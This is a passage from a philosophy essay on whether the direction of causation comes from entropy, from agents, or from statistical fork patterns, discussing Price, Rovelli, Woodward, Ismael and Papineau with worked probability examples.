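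Adlam (2023), in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence is Not Statistical*, sets out a reply from the account's defenders before criticizing it. If anybody recorded where the gas started, we hold that record fixed when we imagine a different present, so the gas's starting position stays the same too. The past can depend on the present only where no record of it survives. Without a record, nobody can know which change would make the difference, or check afterwards that it did, so the experimenter has a kind of influence over the gas's past but cannot control it.

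This reply seems good enough for the lottery, since an influence that nobody could ever use gives nobody a reason to act. Adlam still finds it strange. If the barrier were only statistical, people who became very skilled at handling single particles should be able to affect the past a little, and no experiment has clearly shown such an effect. Physics describes many mechanisms for influencing the future, but adding others for influencing the past means assuming many mechanisms that, by their nature, leave no evidence.

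Adlam also argues from contradiction. Suppose one device carries a bit, a 0 or a 1, an hour forwards in time, and another carries a bit an hour back. If the two are connected in a loop with a switch that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, the bit that enters the loop must differ from itself. Since a contradiction can't happen even once, Adlam concludes that something stricter than statistics must forbid the loop. She proposes that the output of a process running in one direction of time can only feed into other processes running in the same direction. Deliberation is a process that turns memories into actions, so actions can feed only into what comes later.

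The argument works well against a dependable channel into the past, but Frisch's gas is not one, because nobody could use it to send a chosen bit. A defender of Albert's view can add that every history that obeys the laws is consistent, so however often people tried to build the loop, some part of it would not work as intended.

Price and Weslake also raise a difficulty about microscopic systems. When a photon passes through two polarizing filters, physicists naturally think that its state between them depends on the setting of the first filter, not the second. But a single photon has negligible entropy. We could use the laboratory's entropy instead to decide which filter counts as the cause, but that resembles Hume's convention, with "the direction in which entropy increases" in place of "later".

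### Would a known ending make action pointless?

Price and Weslake argue that a constraint on the distant past doesn't explain why nobody can affect the past, because an equally tight constraint on the distant future wouldn't stop people from affecting the future. They imagine God revealing the exact final state of the universe, some fifteen billion years from now. People would give up on preventing that state, but they'd have no reason to stop making dinner. By symmetry, a special state in the distant past shouldn't make it absurd to try to affect last week.

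A nearer constraint can even seem to give people new powers. Price and Weslake adapt an old story in which a traveller is certain to meet Death at noon. At five past nine she is in Aleppo airport with a boarding pass for Damascus. Death refuses to fly, so he is already on the road to the city where they will meet, and she can't find out which one it is. She can't avoid him, but she can still choose whether to board the plane, and her choice seems to determine which way he set out earlier that morning.

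Price and Weslake use this to argue that the Past Hypothesis might allow influence to zigzag, from the present into the past and then forward to other parts of the present. Albert's account allows that if someone had lifted her little finger a moment ago, a few atoms would have been in slightly different places billions of years ago. Small differences grow over that time, so much of the rest of the universe might now be different too. A defender of Albert can answer that we hold the rest of the present macrostate fixed when we imagine the lifted finger. Price and Weslake reply that this rules out effects elsewhere in the present only by stipulating that there are none.

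The zigzag is a real problem for the theory, but the argument from a known ending is less convincing. On Albert's account, the Past Hypothesis gives causation its direction through records. Entropy has been rising since the early universe, so the present is full of traces of the past. A constraint fifteen billion years in the future leaves no traces today, as long as entropy is still rising here. If it were strong enough to make entropy fall today, there would be traces of future events, and creatures who could read them might well regard those events as settled. So for people in our position, a distant ending isn't equivalent to a distant beginning.

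This defence brings Albert's view closer to Price's. The past now counts as settled because people can find out about it before they choose, which is also Price's reason for treating it as fixed in deliberation.

### What it costs to choose

Some physicists accept that causal direction has to do with agents and look for thermodynamic processes inside the agent that explain it. Carlo Rovelli (2022) argues in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* that entropy gives causation its direction both through the world and through the agent.

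He illustrates the route through the world with a stone that falls into a pond and sends out circular waves. If we imagine that the stone hadn't fallen but keep the pond's past the same, the water stays calm. If we keep its future the same instead, the waves must still spread out from that spot, so the water must already have been moving in just the right way to produce them. The laws of mechanics allow this, but nobody has ever seen it happen.

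The difference exists because the stone is far out of equilibrium with the water. A 100-gram stone moving at five metres per second has about 10²⁰ times the typical thermal energy of a molecule. If it had only as much energy as a molecule, its arrival would be lost among the random motions of the water, and the pond would show no effect. Rovelli also considers two stones that collide in empty space without friction. He says that nothing in this collision picks out a direction, and that people call the later velocities the effect because of their own orientation in time.

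The route through the agent starts from what choosing involves. An agent who picks one of N alternatives creates

I = log₂ N

bits of information, so a choice among eight options creates three bits. Before the choice, the macrostate of the world leaves open which option the agent will take, and afterwards it doesn't. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues that this information must come from somewhere, and that the only available source is an increase in entropy. The agent must therefore dissipate free energy, which means turning energy that could have done useful work into heat.

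His model is very simple. A hot body, the agent, occasionally touches one of N colder bodies, which together make up the world. Let the temperatures be Tₐ and T_w, let C be the agent's heat capacity, let t be the average time between contacts, and let τ be the much longer time the agent takes to cool. Each contact transfers heat of about

Q = C Tₐ t/τ,

so entropy rises by

ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/Tₐ = C (t/τ)(Tₐ − T_w)/T_w.

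In Rovelli's model, a hot agent touches one of N cold bodies. The bodies all start at the same temperature, and the one touched is warmer for a while afterwards, which represents the agent's choice. Rovelli requires log₂ N to be less than ΔS, the entropy increase from the heat flow, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. If the agent is no hotter than the world, ΔS is zero and no choice is possible. The macroscopic branching happens towards the future because heat flows from hot to cold.

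The bound is tiny and matters only because it is greater than zero. At room temperature, one bit requires dissipating about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while a human brain uses roughly twenty joules every second.

A hot body that warms whatever it touches isn't much like a person making a decision. Rovelli uses "agent" for any system whose own physics we leave out of the description, so the wind can be an agent when it compresses a mass of air. He also says that when a computer picks a chess move by following rules, the choice produces no entropy, because the computer's macroscopic state already fixes the move. So his argument covers only choices that an observer couldn't predict from the agent's macroscopic state. Someone who deliberates carefully and acts on her reasons may be closer to the chess computer than to the hot body.

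### A machine that learns by acting

In *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023) describe an agent with more structure, which they call a causal agent. It is a theoretical machine with sensors, actuators and a learning device, and an outside power supply keeps it far from thermal equilibrium.

A sensor stays in a low-energy state until something outside pushes it into a higher one, so the world does work on the sensor. An actuator stays in a high-energy state, like a wound spring, until the machine releases it and it does work on the world. The machine has to use power to keep both ready, and both give off heat. An earlier version of the paper, *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020), points out that reversing time in the equations turns each sensor into an actuator and each actuator into a sensor. In this machine,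 the difference between perceiving and acting depends on which way entropy increases.

The learning device is a physical system with adjustable settings, such as voltages, that work like the weights in a neural network. Whenever the machine acts, the device receives a copy of the action and predicts the sensor's reading. Another component compares the prediction with the actual reading, and any mismatch changes the settings.

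The simplest example is a machine that fires particles at a small hill. Low-energy particles roll back to it, and high-energy particles go over the top and never return. At first the machine fires both kinds equally often. Each time a particle fails to come back, feedback lowers the probability p₊ of a high-energy shot:

p₊(next) = p₊(now) × [1 − λ(1 − s)],

where s is 1 if the particle returned and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1, then twenty lost particles bring p₊ down from 0.5 to about 0.06.

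Arguably, this machine has only lost a habit. The version with a predictor is a better candidate for having learned something. Its device needs just one weight and one bias (a constant added to the weighted input). A negative weight represents the rule that a low-energy shot brings a particle back and a high-energy shot doesn't. A weight of zero represents a world in which the shot's energy makes no difference, because the hill is high enough to stop every particle or low enough to stop none. Milburn and colleagues say that the causal relations just *are* these settings.

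Milburn and Shrapnel also consider a machine with two on–off actuators and a sensor that responds when exactly one of them is on. There are sixteen possible rules connecting two such inputs to one output. A standard result in learning theory says that a rule consistent with

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln 16)

random trials has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 5% error rate and 99% confidence, this comes to 148 trials. They insist that the machine must act, and that sensors alone aren't enough. A rover on Mars would find its light and temperature readings correlated in the way that barometers and storms are, without either causing the other.

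### Does saving power make a machine learn?

Milburn and colleagues claim that the machine makes the fewest errors when it dissipates the least power. If they are right, nobody has to give the machine a goal, because saving energy would be enough to make it learn. The hill example seems to support them, since every high-energy shot wastes a particle and its energy.

For the learning device they derive a relation between the average error ε and the average energy E of its output. Apart from a scaling constant, it is

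ΔE = −2 n E₀ Δε,

where n is +1 or −1, depending on which output is correct, and E₀ sets the energy difference between the two outputs. The equation shows that the error and the energy stop changing at the same time, when training is complete. It doesn't show that a device that saves energy will learn the right answer. If the correct output is the high-energy one, n is +1, and reducing the error *raises* the energy. A device that never adjusted its settings would also keep both quantities constant, without learning anything.

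Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, had stressed that a machine learns better the more heat it can generate, which sounds like the opposite. The two statements are compatible if training uses a lot of energy and running a trained machine uses little. But whether good predictions save power must depend on the machine's surroundings. They do in the hill example because it makes the high-energy shots the wasteful ones.

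### Same hardware, same causes

Each of these machines fires at random, so any two will have different histories. Milburn and colleagues argue that machines with the same hardware and environment will still settle on the same causal relations, apart from small errors. Evans and colleagues say that such machines share a perspective, and that their agreement is the kind of objectivity causal claims have. This answers the complaint that agency theories make causation depend on human beings, because the machines are not human.

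The agreement is not evidence for perspectivalism, though. Both machines learn the same rule because they face the same hill, and someone who thinks causation is wholly objective would expect that too. Hardware does affect what a machine can find out. A machine that can only emit and detect light will learn about lenses and mirrors and nothing about sound, but its conclusions don't conflict with those of a machine that uses a loudspeaker and a microphone. To get real disagreement about which event is the cause, Evans and colleagues turn to regions of the universe where entropy increases in opposite directions. This case has the same weakness as Price's reversed agents, because the surroundings are reversed too.

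The machine also picks its actions at random. Milburn and Shrapnel admit, crediting Price with the point, that it is too simple to explain an agent's control over what it does. The design explains how the flow of energy gives sensing and acting a direction, but the machine does not deliberate. This is a serious gap if causal direction is supposed to come from deliberation.

### Are records enough?

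In *The Open Universe*, Ismael explains the "practical arrow", our sense that we can affect the future and not the past, without a special account of deliberation. She calls it the flip side of the fact that we know far more about the past than about the future. Physical processes leave records of earlier events. An agent who walks across a beach will leave footprints, so she can predict them, and if she wants footprints there, she can take that route. The effects of her actions are just records of those actions. The explanation assumes the entropy gradient and an agent who uses what she knows, but no causal direction.

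Price accepts that this explains how people affect the future, but objects that it doesn't explain why they can't affect the past. An action also provides evidence about what came before it, as the woman's doughnut did about the angel on her shoulder, so he asks why someone shouldn't act for the sake of the earlier event. Ismael stresses that an agent's knowledge interferes with what it is about, because a person who predicts her own behaviour can then change it. Price thinks this could be part of the answer, but only if we add his earlier point that deliberation comes just before the action, and so breaks the action's usual links with the past but not with the future.

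Price seems to be right that the asymmetry of records alone can't explain the direction of causation. It even makes the puzzle harder, because a choice is itself a trace of whatever led up to it, and traces are evidence about the past. If people can't use their own choices as such evidence, the reason must have something to do with choosing. But Price's appeal to choosing isn't independent of thermodynamics. He agrees that agents deliberate before they act, and not after, because of the entropy gradient their existence depends on.

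### What is left to disagree about

By this point each side has accepted much of the other's position. Price accepts that agents' orientation in time comes from entropy, and Rovelli agrees with Price that people care about causes because they deliberate.

Even the frictionless collision no longer clearly divides them. Rovelli says its direction comes from us, which is what Price says about the asteroid swinging past a planet. A stricter third-arrow theorist can say the collision has no causal direction and people describe it in whichever way suits them. That disagreement is only about whether to use the word "cause", since both sides agree on what the stones do.

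An agent whose direction in time was opposite to that of its surroundings would be a better test. But an agent needs a supply of low-entropy energy, and it is hard to see how it could get one in surroundings where, by its own clock, entropy was falling and heat was turning back into fuel. Price's virtual world avoids this problem only because the player and her computer both get their energy in the ordinary way. So there may be no physically possible experiment for which the two views lead to different predictions.

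The third-arrow view and Price's view still differ over whether agents help explain causal direction. Rovelli points out that people say a meteorite caused a crater on the Moon without supposing that the meteorite deliberated. To treat its arrival as an intervention, they only have to ignore where it came from. On a third-arrow view, the entropy gradient makes the crater the effect, and agents are well placed to notice this because the same gradient produced them. On Price's view, the gradient produces agents, and the impact counts as the cause because an agent who could control it would thereby control the crater. But meteorites were making craters on the Moon for billions of years before any agents existed.

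## Would there be causes and effects if there were no agents?

Menzies and Price (1993) hold that an event A causes a distinct event B just in case bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Moon's craters are awkward for this theory because no agent brought about the meteorite impacts that formed them. Van Aken (2018), in *Causal Interactionism*, raises the same problem with the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago, although he defends an agency theory himself. If causes need agents, it would seem that nothing caused the dinosaurs' extinction.

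Menzies and Price expected this complaint. They argued that the usual objections to their theory are no stronger than parallel objections to a familiar theory of colour, which philosophers already know how to answer.

### Causes and colours

On that theory, an object is red if and only if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. Philosophers call a quality secondary if they explain it by the response it produces in people. Shape is not secondary in this sense, because we can define a sphere without mentioning how it looks to anyone. Menzies and Price proposed that causation is also a secondary quality, but one that depends on our capacity to act rather than to see.

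The comparison with colour fairly easily answers the complaint that agency theorists confuse how people find out about causes (often by experiment) with what causes are. People find out that tomatoes are red by looking at them, and on the colour theory, being red is also a matter of how tomatoes look. A theory can give human responses both roles without confusing the two, though this shows only that such a theory is coherent.

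Someone who accepts the colour theory can still say that sunsets had colours before eyes evolved. When we ask what colour an ancient sunset was, we apply our own standards and ask how it would have looked to somebody with our eyes. The sunset doesn't depend on human beings, even though the concept of red does. In the same way, Menzies and Price can say that the asteroid killed the dinosaurs, because sending an asteroid into the Earth would have been an effective way to kill them. So their answer is that, by our standards, there would be causes without agents.

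### Is "bringing about" already causal?

The circularity objection, that "bringing about" is already a causal idea, is harder to answer. It combines the claim that people need the idea of agency before they can have the idea of a cause with the claim that they can't have the idea of agency first, because it is itself causal. In 1993 Menzies and Price accepted the first claim but denied the second, on the grounds that people learn what agency is by acting.

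Woodward thought Menzies and Price's appeal to experience relied on an outdated picture of learning, in which concepts come from conscious experiences. Much of what people learn about causes consists of skills and habits. Price replied that he and Menzies meant "experience" as employers mean it in job advertisements, where teaching experience means having taught, not having watched lessons.

Price now prefers to deny the other claim. He argues that our ancestors had to be agents but didn't have to think of themselves as agents. He imagines early humans who grunt "red" at tomatoes. An anthropologist would describe them as responding to the experience of seeing red, but they can grunt without any concept of experience. Likewise, people could have started using causal words because they were agents, without first having a theory of what agents do.

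He calls this project philosophical anthropology. It aims to explain why creatures in our situation came to think and talk in causal terms, not to define causation. The anthropologist can use causal words freely because she isn't trying to teach them to anyone.

This removes the circle, but it also limits what the theory can explain. Price concedes that an agency theory would be a poor answer to the question of what a world must contain for there to be causes in it. It would be like explaining bricks as things made from a special kind of brick. The anthropological version avoids the circle by not addressing that question. The anthropologist's story also includes causes, such as hunger, falling fruit and natural selection, many of which were at work before anybody could talk about them. Price accepts this because he regards agency as an ordinary part of the causal web. But a story that assumes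 causes came before agents can hardly show that causes depend on agents.

### Continental plates

Menzies and Price's own example of a cause that nobody can manipulate is the friction between continental plates that produced the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They rejected the suggestion that if, impossibly, somebody could move the plates, she could produce earthquakes. Their reason was the known puzzles about dispositions that would vanish, or fail to show themselves, as soon as anyone tested them.

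They relied instead on the resemblance between the real plates and models whose plates seismologists can push. They argued that when pushing a model plate is a way of shaking the model city, this is because of certain basic features of the model, which we can describe without causal words. The real plates share these features, so we infer that the real friction caused the real earthquake.

Woodward objects that small models are often misleading, because a process that hardly matters on a laboratory bench can dominate at the scale of a continent. The model resembles the plates in the right way only if the same *causal* processes are at work in both, so Menzies and Price haven't explained causation without relying on the idea of causation.

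Price answers that Woodward is in the same position. Everyone believes that there are causes inside the Sun and in distant galaxies, where nobody will ever intervene. If Woodward bases this belief on non-causal similarities, Menzies and Price can do so too. If he bases it on a principle such as the sameness of physics everywhere, they can use that principle too. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't save the 1993 definition, which defines causes without mentioning them and so needs a kind of resemblance that can also be described without mentioning them. Woodward doesn't need one because he never offered such a definition.

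Some causes operated where no agent could have existed. Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms. It is unclear what we should imagine when asked what a person could have brought about there.

His solution is to leave the person out of the definition of an intervention. An intervention need only be possible in the sense that some well-supported theory describes it coherently and implies what would follow. Nobody can move the Moon, but Newton's theory implies that if it were twice as far away, its tidal pull on the Earth would be one-eighth as strong. That is enough to make sense of the claim that the Moon causes tides, and the calculation doesn't depend on who or what moves the Moon.

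### The drug that did nothing

Woodward's best-known counterexample to agency theories is the ineffective drug that seems to work because being given it cheers patients up (the placebo effect).

Suppose that 40% of patients recover if nobody treats them, and 60% recover if a doctor gives them a pill of any kind. (These numbers are invented.) Then

P(recovery | experimenter freely gives the drug) = 0.60,

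P(recovery | she doesn't) = 0.40.

The correlation between taking the drug and recovering persists when a free agent decides who takes it. So a theory that equates causes with correlations that persist in this way falsely implies that the drug cures people.

To deal with such cases, Woodward replaces the free act with an intervention, which he defines by four conditions. Let X be whether a patient takes the drug, let Y be whether she recovers, and let I be whatever settles X. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets these conditions:

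- **I is the only cause of X.** Patients who buy the drug for themselves, or secretly spit it out, violate this condition.
- **I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.** The placebo effect violates this one, because the experimenter's act cheers patients up whatever is in the pill.
- **Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.** An experimenter who picks out the healthier patients for treatment violates this condition, because their health influences both her choice and their recovery.
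- **I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.** It would be a mistake, for example, to move the treated patients to a quieter ward.

The experimenter can fix her trial by giving everyone else an identical sugar pill. With the numbers above, 60% of each group will then recover, and the drug's apparent benefit will disappear.

None of the conditions refers to freedom or human beings, so a coin toss can meet all of them. A free act can also fail to meet them. Woodward gives the example of an experimenter who doesn't notice that her patients' health is influencing her choice of who gets a drug. Her choices are voluntary in every ordinary sense, but they are still a bad guide to what the drug does.

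So freedom is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intervention. Menzies and Price's definition gets the placebo case wrong. They could fix this by requiring that the free act affect recovery only through the drug, but "affect" is a causal word, so they would have to give up a definition free of causal words.

Woodward, too, defines interventions entirely in causal terms, and he acknowledges that his definition therefore can't explain causation to someone who has no concept of it. But the definition doesn't require an experimenter to know already whether the drug causes recovery. She can find out by using what she knows about other causes, such as cheerfulness and general health. On Pearl's definition, by contrast, an intervention on X leaves every other mechanism in place, apparently including any that links X to Y. That makes it harder to use interventions to explain what it is for X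 to cause Y.

The definition isn't empty, either, because some theories of causation conflict with it. If a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, Woodward's account implies that the omission caused the death, since watering the plant would have saved it. Philosophers who think a cause must pass energy or momentum to its effect have to deny that the omission caused the death.

### What Price concedes

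Price says Woodward is entirely right about the placebo case, and accepts his explanation of why free action usually seems good enough. Woodward suggests that people treat their own voluntary acts as interventions by default, and assume that whatever happens soon afterwards is the result. A guest who flips an unfamiliar switch and sees the light come on will usually be right to conclude that the switch controls the light. A baby whose leg is tied to a mobile with a string learns in much the same way.

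Price thinks this fits the comparison with colour. In a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, an assistant in a tie shop learns that ties can look the wrong colour under electric light. He still judges colours by looking, but now treats his first impression as something he may have to correct. Price thinks people similarly start from acting and learn to allow for placebos and biased experimenters.

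He also makes a concession about Woodward's distinction between three kinds of agent. If an ape that shakes branches to get fruit has a purely egocentric view, it has learned only that fruit falls when it shakes a branch itself. With what Woodward calls an agent causal viewpoint, it also understands that fruit falls when other apes shake the branch. With a fully causal viewpoint, it understands that fruit falls even when the wind shakes the branch and no agent is involved. An ape with this viewpoint could watch the wind bring down fruit and think of shaking the branch itself.

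The 1993 paper had nothing like this, which Price calls a clear advance. He says that fully defending the colour comparison would require studying how people take the corresponding steps with colour, from a private sensation to something other people see too, and then to a property the tomato has even when no one is in the room.

However, Price doesn't accept that everyone who takes the last step reaches the same result. Creatures with different eyes could come to treat a different set of colours as properties of tomatoes. He argues that creatures with the opposite orientation in time could likewise come to treat causation as running the other way. For the same reason, he denies that interventions are a single natural kind that agents simply discovered.

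Van Aken thinks both men are slightly mistaken. He separates overt agency, such as moving one's arm, from mental agency, such as deliberate reasoning, and argues that Woodward's theory needs only the second. Causal models probably do need mental agency, since somebody has to choose the variables and think about changing them. It is less clear that causes themselves need it, because what a model describes may not depend on the person who makes the model, just as a coastline doesn't depend on the person who maps it.

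### Is it magical thinking?

Woodward has a blunter objection to making causes depend on people. Suppose that flipping a switch is a way of turning on a light. He thinks it would be "bizarre and magical" to believe that our ability to flip the switch, or our interest in doing so, creates the connection between the switch and the light, since that would give people the powers of gods.

Price doesn't hold the view this objection attacks, though the objection would be devastating if he did. He thinks we should say that the connection would have been there without us, just as sunsets would have been red without us. He also turns the charge around, arguing that if agents with another orientation would judge causes differently, then the person who insists that only *our* judgements are correct is the one confusing us with gods.

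Woodward also asks what the point of causal thinking would be if only correlations existed outside our heads. It would be odd for evolution to produce animals that spent effort projecting causes onto the world. Price's answer relies on the philosopher John Perry's work on words such as "here" and "now". A creature that needs to find food can't do without such ideas, even though they depend on where and when it is. Causal thinking could be similarly useful to us because we are agents who have to decide what to do.

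This is a good answer, but accepting it means accepting part of Woodward's view. "Here" is useful because there is a fact about where the creature is standing. If causal thinking is useful in the same way, there must be facts about what happens when agents like us act, and those facts are not up to the agents.

### Ways of depending on us

Ismael thinks much of this dispute comes from failing to separate different ways a concept can depend on the people who use it.

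With some words, the context supplies something the speaker hasn't mentioned. "The shop is nearby" doesn't mention the speaker's location, but whether it is true depends on where she is. Ismael calls this implicit relativization and distinguishes it from indexicals, such as "here" and "I", which also depend on the context but refer explicitly to the place or the person. In both cases, the same sentence can be true for one speaker and false for another.

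She calls the remaining kind pragmatic dependence. Here the truth of the claim doesn't depend on the speaker, and facts about people explain only why they have the concept. For example, we can define visible light as radiation with wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres, without mentioning eyes. But we could define any number of other bands the same way, and only facts about human eyes explain why this one has a name.

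Ismael argues that causation depends on us in this last way, and that Price's comparisons with "foreigner" and "near" are misleading. Anyone who can use "foreigner" properly knows that an American becomes one on arriving in China. But people use "cause" properly without any idea that its direction might depend on their orientation in time. If a newspaper announced the discovery of creatures "for whom effects precede causes", most readers wouldn't know what that meant.

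Ismael compares the time-reversed agents with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet where a chemical other than H2O, called XYZ, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. The inhabitants call it "water", but most philosophers say that it isn't water. Similarly, we could say that reversed agents use "cause" for something that isn't causation. When Ismael put the case informally to students and to friends outside philosophy, their answers were divided, and most had no strong opinion. She concludes that ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has needed to talk to such creatures.

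This is a strong argument about what the word "cause" means, but, as Ismael agrees, it does not refute Price's more interesting claim. Before Einstein, people who called two events simultaneous did not mean "relative to my state of motion", yet physicists discovered that simultaneity depends on a frame of reference. Ismael thinks the direction of causation is frame-dependent in this sense. On this view, Price is right about where the direction comes from, and Woodward is right that causal claims are not about people.

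### Can a pragmatist be a realist?

DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, sides more firmly with Woodward. He finds a premise of Price's positive argument unacceptable, and he also rejects the assumption that anyone who explains causal concepts by their practical use must be a perspectivalist. He thinks people can pick out the causal relation by its use to them even though the relation itself is objective. His dissertation made a similar case for scientific concepts more broadly, according to Ohio State University's *Congratulations to Dr. Jason DeWitt on his Ph.D* (2025).

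A concept can have practical origins and still pick out something objective. People picked out water by its usefulness for drinking and washing, but H₂O is still objective. So the practical origins of causal concepts don't show that causes depend on a perspective. Price needs a further argument, and Ismael treats the one about the reversed agents as central. Price calls these agents' perspective "as valid as ours".

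Apart from DeWitt's criticism, the argument depends heavily on that phrase, which can be read in two ways. It might mean that the creatures' causal beliefs would serve them as well as ours serve us. A realist can accept that, because the creatures might be tracking a different relation, as the drinkers of XYZ are. Or it might mean that they and we would disagree about the same relation and neither would be wrong. That would establish perspectivalism, but it is very close to what Price set out to prove.

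Realists also face a difficulty. Practice can identify an objective relation only if there is only one suitable relation. When the asteroid swings past a planet, there seem to be two, each the mirror image of the other. DeWitt argues that Ismael's view is consistent with his realism. This is plausible, because Ismael thinks causal claims can be true without being about agents. But she also denies that the direction of causal influence is part of the mind-independent world, so a realist who accepts her whole account gives up much of what the third-arrow view was meant to protect.

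### What agents of both kinds could agree on

Humans and reversed agents could agree about many facts that have no direction in time. They could use the same table to match the asteroid's path on one side of the planet with its path on the other. They would agree that a heavier planet bends the path more and that the planet's colour makes no difference. They could also agree that barometer readings and storms are correlated, and that the correlation disappears among days with the same air pressure.

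They would disagree about which side of the encounter a nudge could change while the other side stayed the same. Agents who share our orientation must agree with us about this, whatever their interests. Their interests can still affect which causes they mention, as with the stranger who might have brought the antibiotics.

It is less clear how much of the direction is left for agents to supply. Ismael points out that we can work out what is five miles north of us from a neutral map once we choose a starting point, but we can't get a causal model from the laws of physics just by choosing a direction of time. She turns to Pearl for what is missing. In his models, somebody decides which variables to treat as outside inputs and which the equations determine. Causal influence then runs from the inputs to the rest. People usually choose earlier variables as inputs because they want to know what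 their actions will lead to.

Later variables would serve equally well as inputs for the asteroid, but not for the stone that falls into a pond. Treating the stone as the input explains why the ripples all around the pond match, while treating each later ripple as a separate input means assuming that thousands of them match for no reason. Reversed agents who watched our pond could notice this asymmetry too, so it doesn't come from our orientation in time. A third-arrow theorist will say that the asymmetry gives causation its direction, and would do so even if nobody had ever existed. Price can accept that the asymmetry would exist without agents, but he will say that it makes the stone the cause only from the point of view of creatures who could throw one.

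## Can a learner that never acts discover causal direction?

Michael Dummett imagined intelligent trees that can observe the world but can't intervene in it. He thought they would still notice that causation has a direction. If the world ran backwards, they would have to explain events by what came after them. Dummett's reason, in a passage that Price quotes, is that the trees would find nothing in the conditions at the time to explain why an apple on the ground started rolling just then, or in that direction. He concluded that they could have some concept of cause, though a thinner one than ours.

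If he is right, causal direction doesn't come from agents, and the stronger forms of perspectivalism face a serious problem. The question also matters for AI, because language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, so they are in roughly the same position as the trees.

### Forks

*Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?* (Papineau, 1993) defends the fork asymmetry, a pattern that the trees could look for. Two effects of a common cause are usually correlated, but the cause screens off the correlation, so once we know whether the cause occurred, knowing about one effect doesn't help us predict the other. Two causes of a common effect are usually uncorrelated to begin with.

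Suppose again that pressure is low on 30% of days, and that storms follow low pressure 80% of the time and other pressure 10% of the time. This time the barometer is imperfect: it falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Then

P(storm) = 0.31,

P(storm | barometer falls) ≈ 0.66,

P(storm | low pressure, barometer falls) = P(storm | low pressure) = 0.80.

The barometer is useful for predicting storms until we know the pressure, and useless afterwards.

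The opposite case is a smoke alarm that sounds if somebody burns the toast or if its battery runs low. Suppose each happens on 10% of days, independently. If we don't know whether the alarm has sounded, a low battery is no evidence about the toast. If the alarm sounds, the probability of burnt toast rises to 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then find that the battery is low, it drops back to 0.10. So learning about a common effect creates a correlation, instead of removing one as learning about a common cause does. These calculations don't use the order of events, so a tree could use the pattern without knowing when each event happened.

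One might try to define causes this way: C's effects are the events correlated with C whose correlation with each other C screens off. Papineau admits that this is too crude. Suppose a wet road screens off the correlation between rain and skidding. Three graphs predict exactly that:

rain → wet road → skid

rain ← wet road ← skid

rain ← wet road → skid

No amount of data on these three variables will favour one graph over the others. But suppose we also record a street-cleaning lorry that wets the road on a schedule unrelated to the weather. The lorry and the rain are independent, yet each is correlated with the wet road, so both must be causes of it. This makes the wet road a collider, which is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. The remaining arrow must run from the road to the skid, because if skids were a separate cause of wet roads, they would be independent of rain, and the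 two are correlated.

Papineau relies on a result by the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. They assume that causally connected variables are correlated, that unconnected ones aren't, and that common causes and intermediate causes screen off the correlations they produce. Given these assumptions, any set of variables could be expanded into a larger set whose correlations determine every causal arrow in the original. Papineau adds the philosophical claim that causal direction *is* the one way of drawing the arrows that fits the correlations. He assumes that the world always contains the extra variables, which is a contingent matter.

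### Where there are no forks

The assumptions have exceptions. Bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both risen for years, so they are correlated, but they presumably have no common cause. Papineau excludes correlations that arise only because each series has its own trend. Influences can also cancel out. Suppose cola makes people gain weight but also makes them exercise more, and the exercise removes exactly the weight the cola added. Cola and weight are then uncorrelated, though each is correlated with exercise, and a statistician would wrongly conclude that both cause exercise. The assumption that such exact cancellations don't happen is called faithfulness.

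Price raised a more fundamental objection. He argued that some situations have causal direction but no forks, such as a world in thermodynamic equilibrium or a microscopic system with no large-scale features. Papineau agrees that these situations have no forks, but replies that they have no causation either. He thinks that when we imagine causal direction in a world at equilibrium, we are imagining something impossible, like heat without molecular motion.

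This reply is consistent, but physicists naturally say that a polarizing filter affects the photon that has just passed through it, and Papineau seems committed to calling this a mistake, or at least a loose way of speaking. The reply also gives no positive reason to identify causal direction with forks. To provide one, he needs to show that forks explain what people use causes for.

### Choices as one more cause

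Price tried to explain the fork asymmetry by human agency, whereas Papineau tries to do the reverse, using the idea of robustness. A conditional probability is robust if it stays the same however its condition came about.

Take a barometer that always falls when the pressure is low, and suppose that somebody also pushes the needle down on a randomly chosen fifth of all days. Then

P(low pressure | needle down) = 0.30/0.44 ≈ 0.68,

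P(low pressure | needle down, somebody pushed it) = 0.30.

Inferring low pressure from a lowered needle fails when someone has pushed the needle down, but inferring a lowered needle from low pressure is robust, because low pressure lowers the needle whatever made the pressure low. The push and the pressure are independent causes of the same effect, like the toast and the battery in the smoke alarm example, so a human decision is one more cause in an ordinary pattern. A tree could discover all this by watching people push needles.

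Dummett and Price also relied on the push's independence from the pressure, but they based that independence on what an agent can know and freely choose. Papineau wants to derive it from the statistics of the world, including human beings, though he says he hasn't worked out the details.

Nancy Cartwright objected that a correlation can fail to be robust without disappearing. In the barometer example, the correlation between the needle and the pressure disappears because pushing the needle always works. If the needle sometimes stuck, and only on high-pressure days, then pushing it down successfully would still be some evidence of low pressure. Papineau suggests that a link whose strength varies with the circumstances is no use for making decisions, so it doesn't count as causal. This seems hasty, since somebody who could make yesterday's lottery win even slightly more likely would want to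 know about it. Papineau explains well why pushing needles doesn't change the weather, but he doesn't prove in general that choices can't be evidence about the past.

### Two variables

With only two variables there are no forks to look for, and the data alone never settle the direction. Any table of probabilities for X and Y can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

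In one model, something sets X, and X then influences Y. A second model swaps the roles of X and Y, and the two always fit the observed data equally well.

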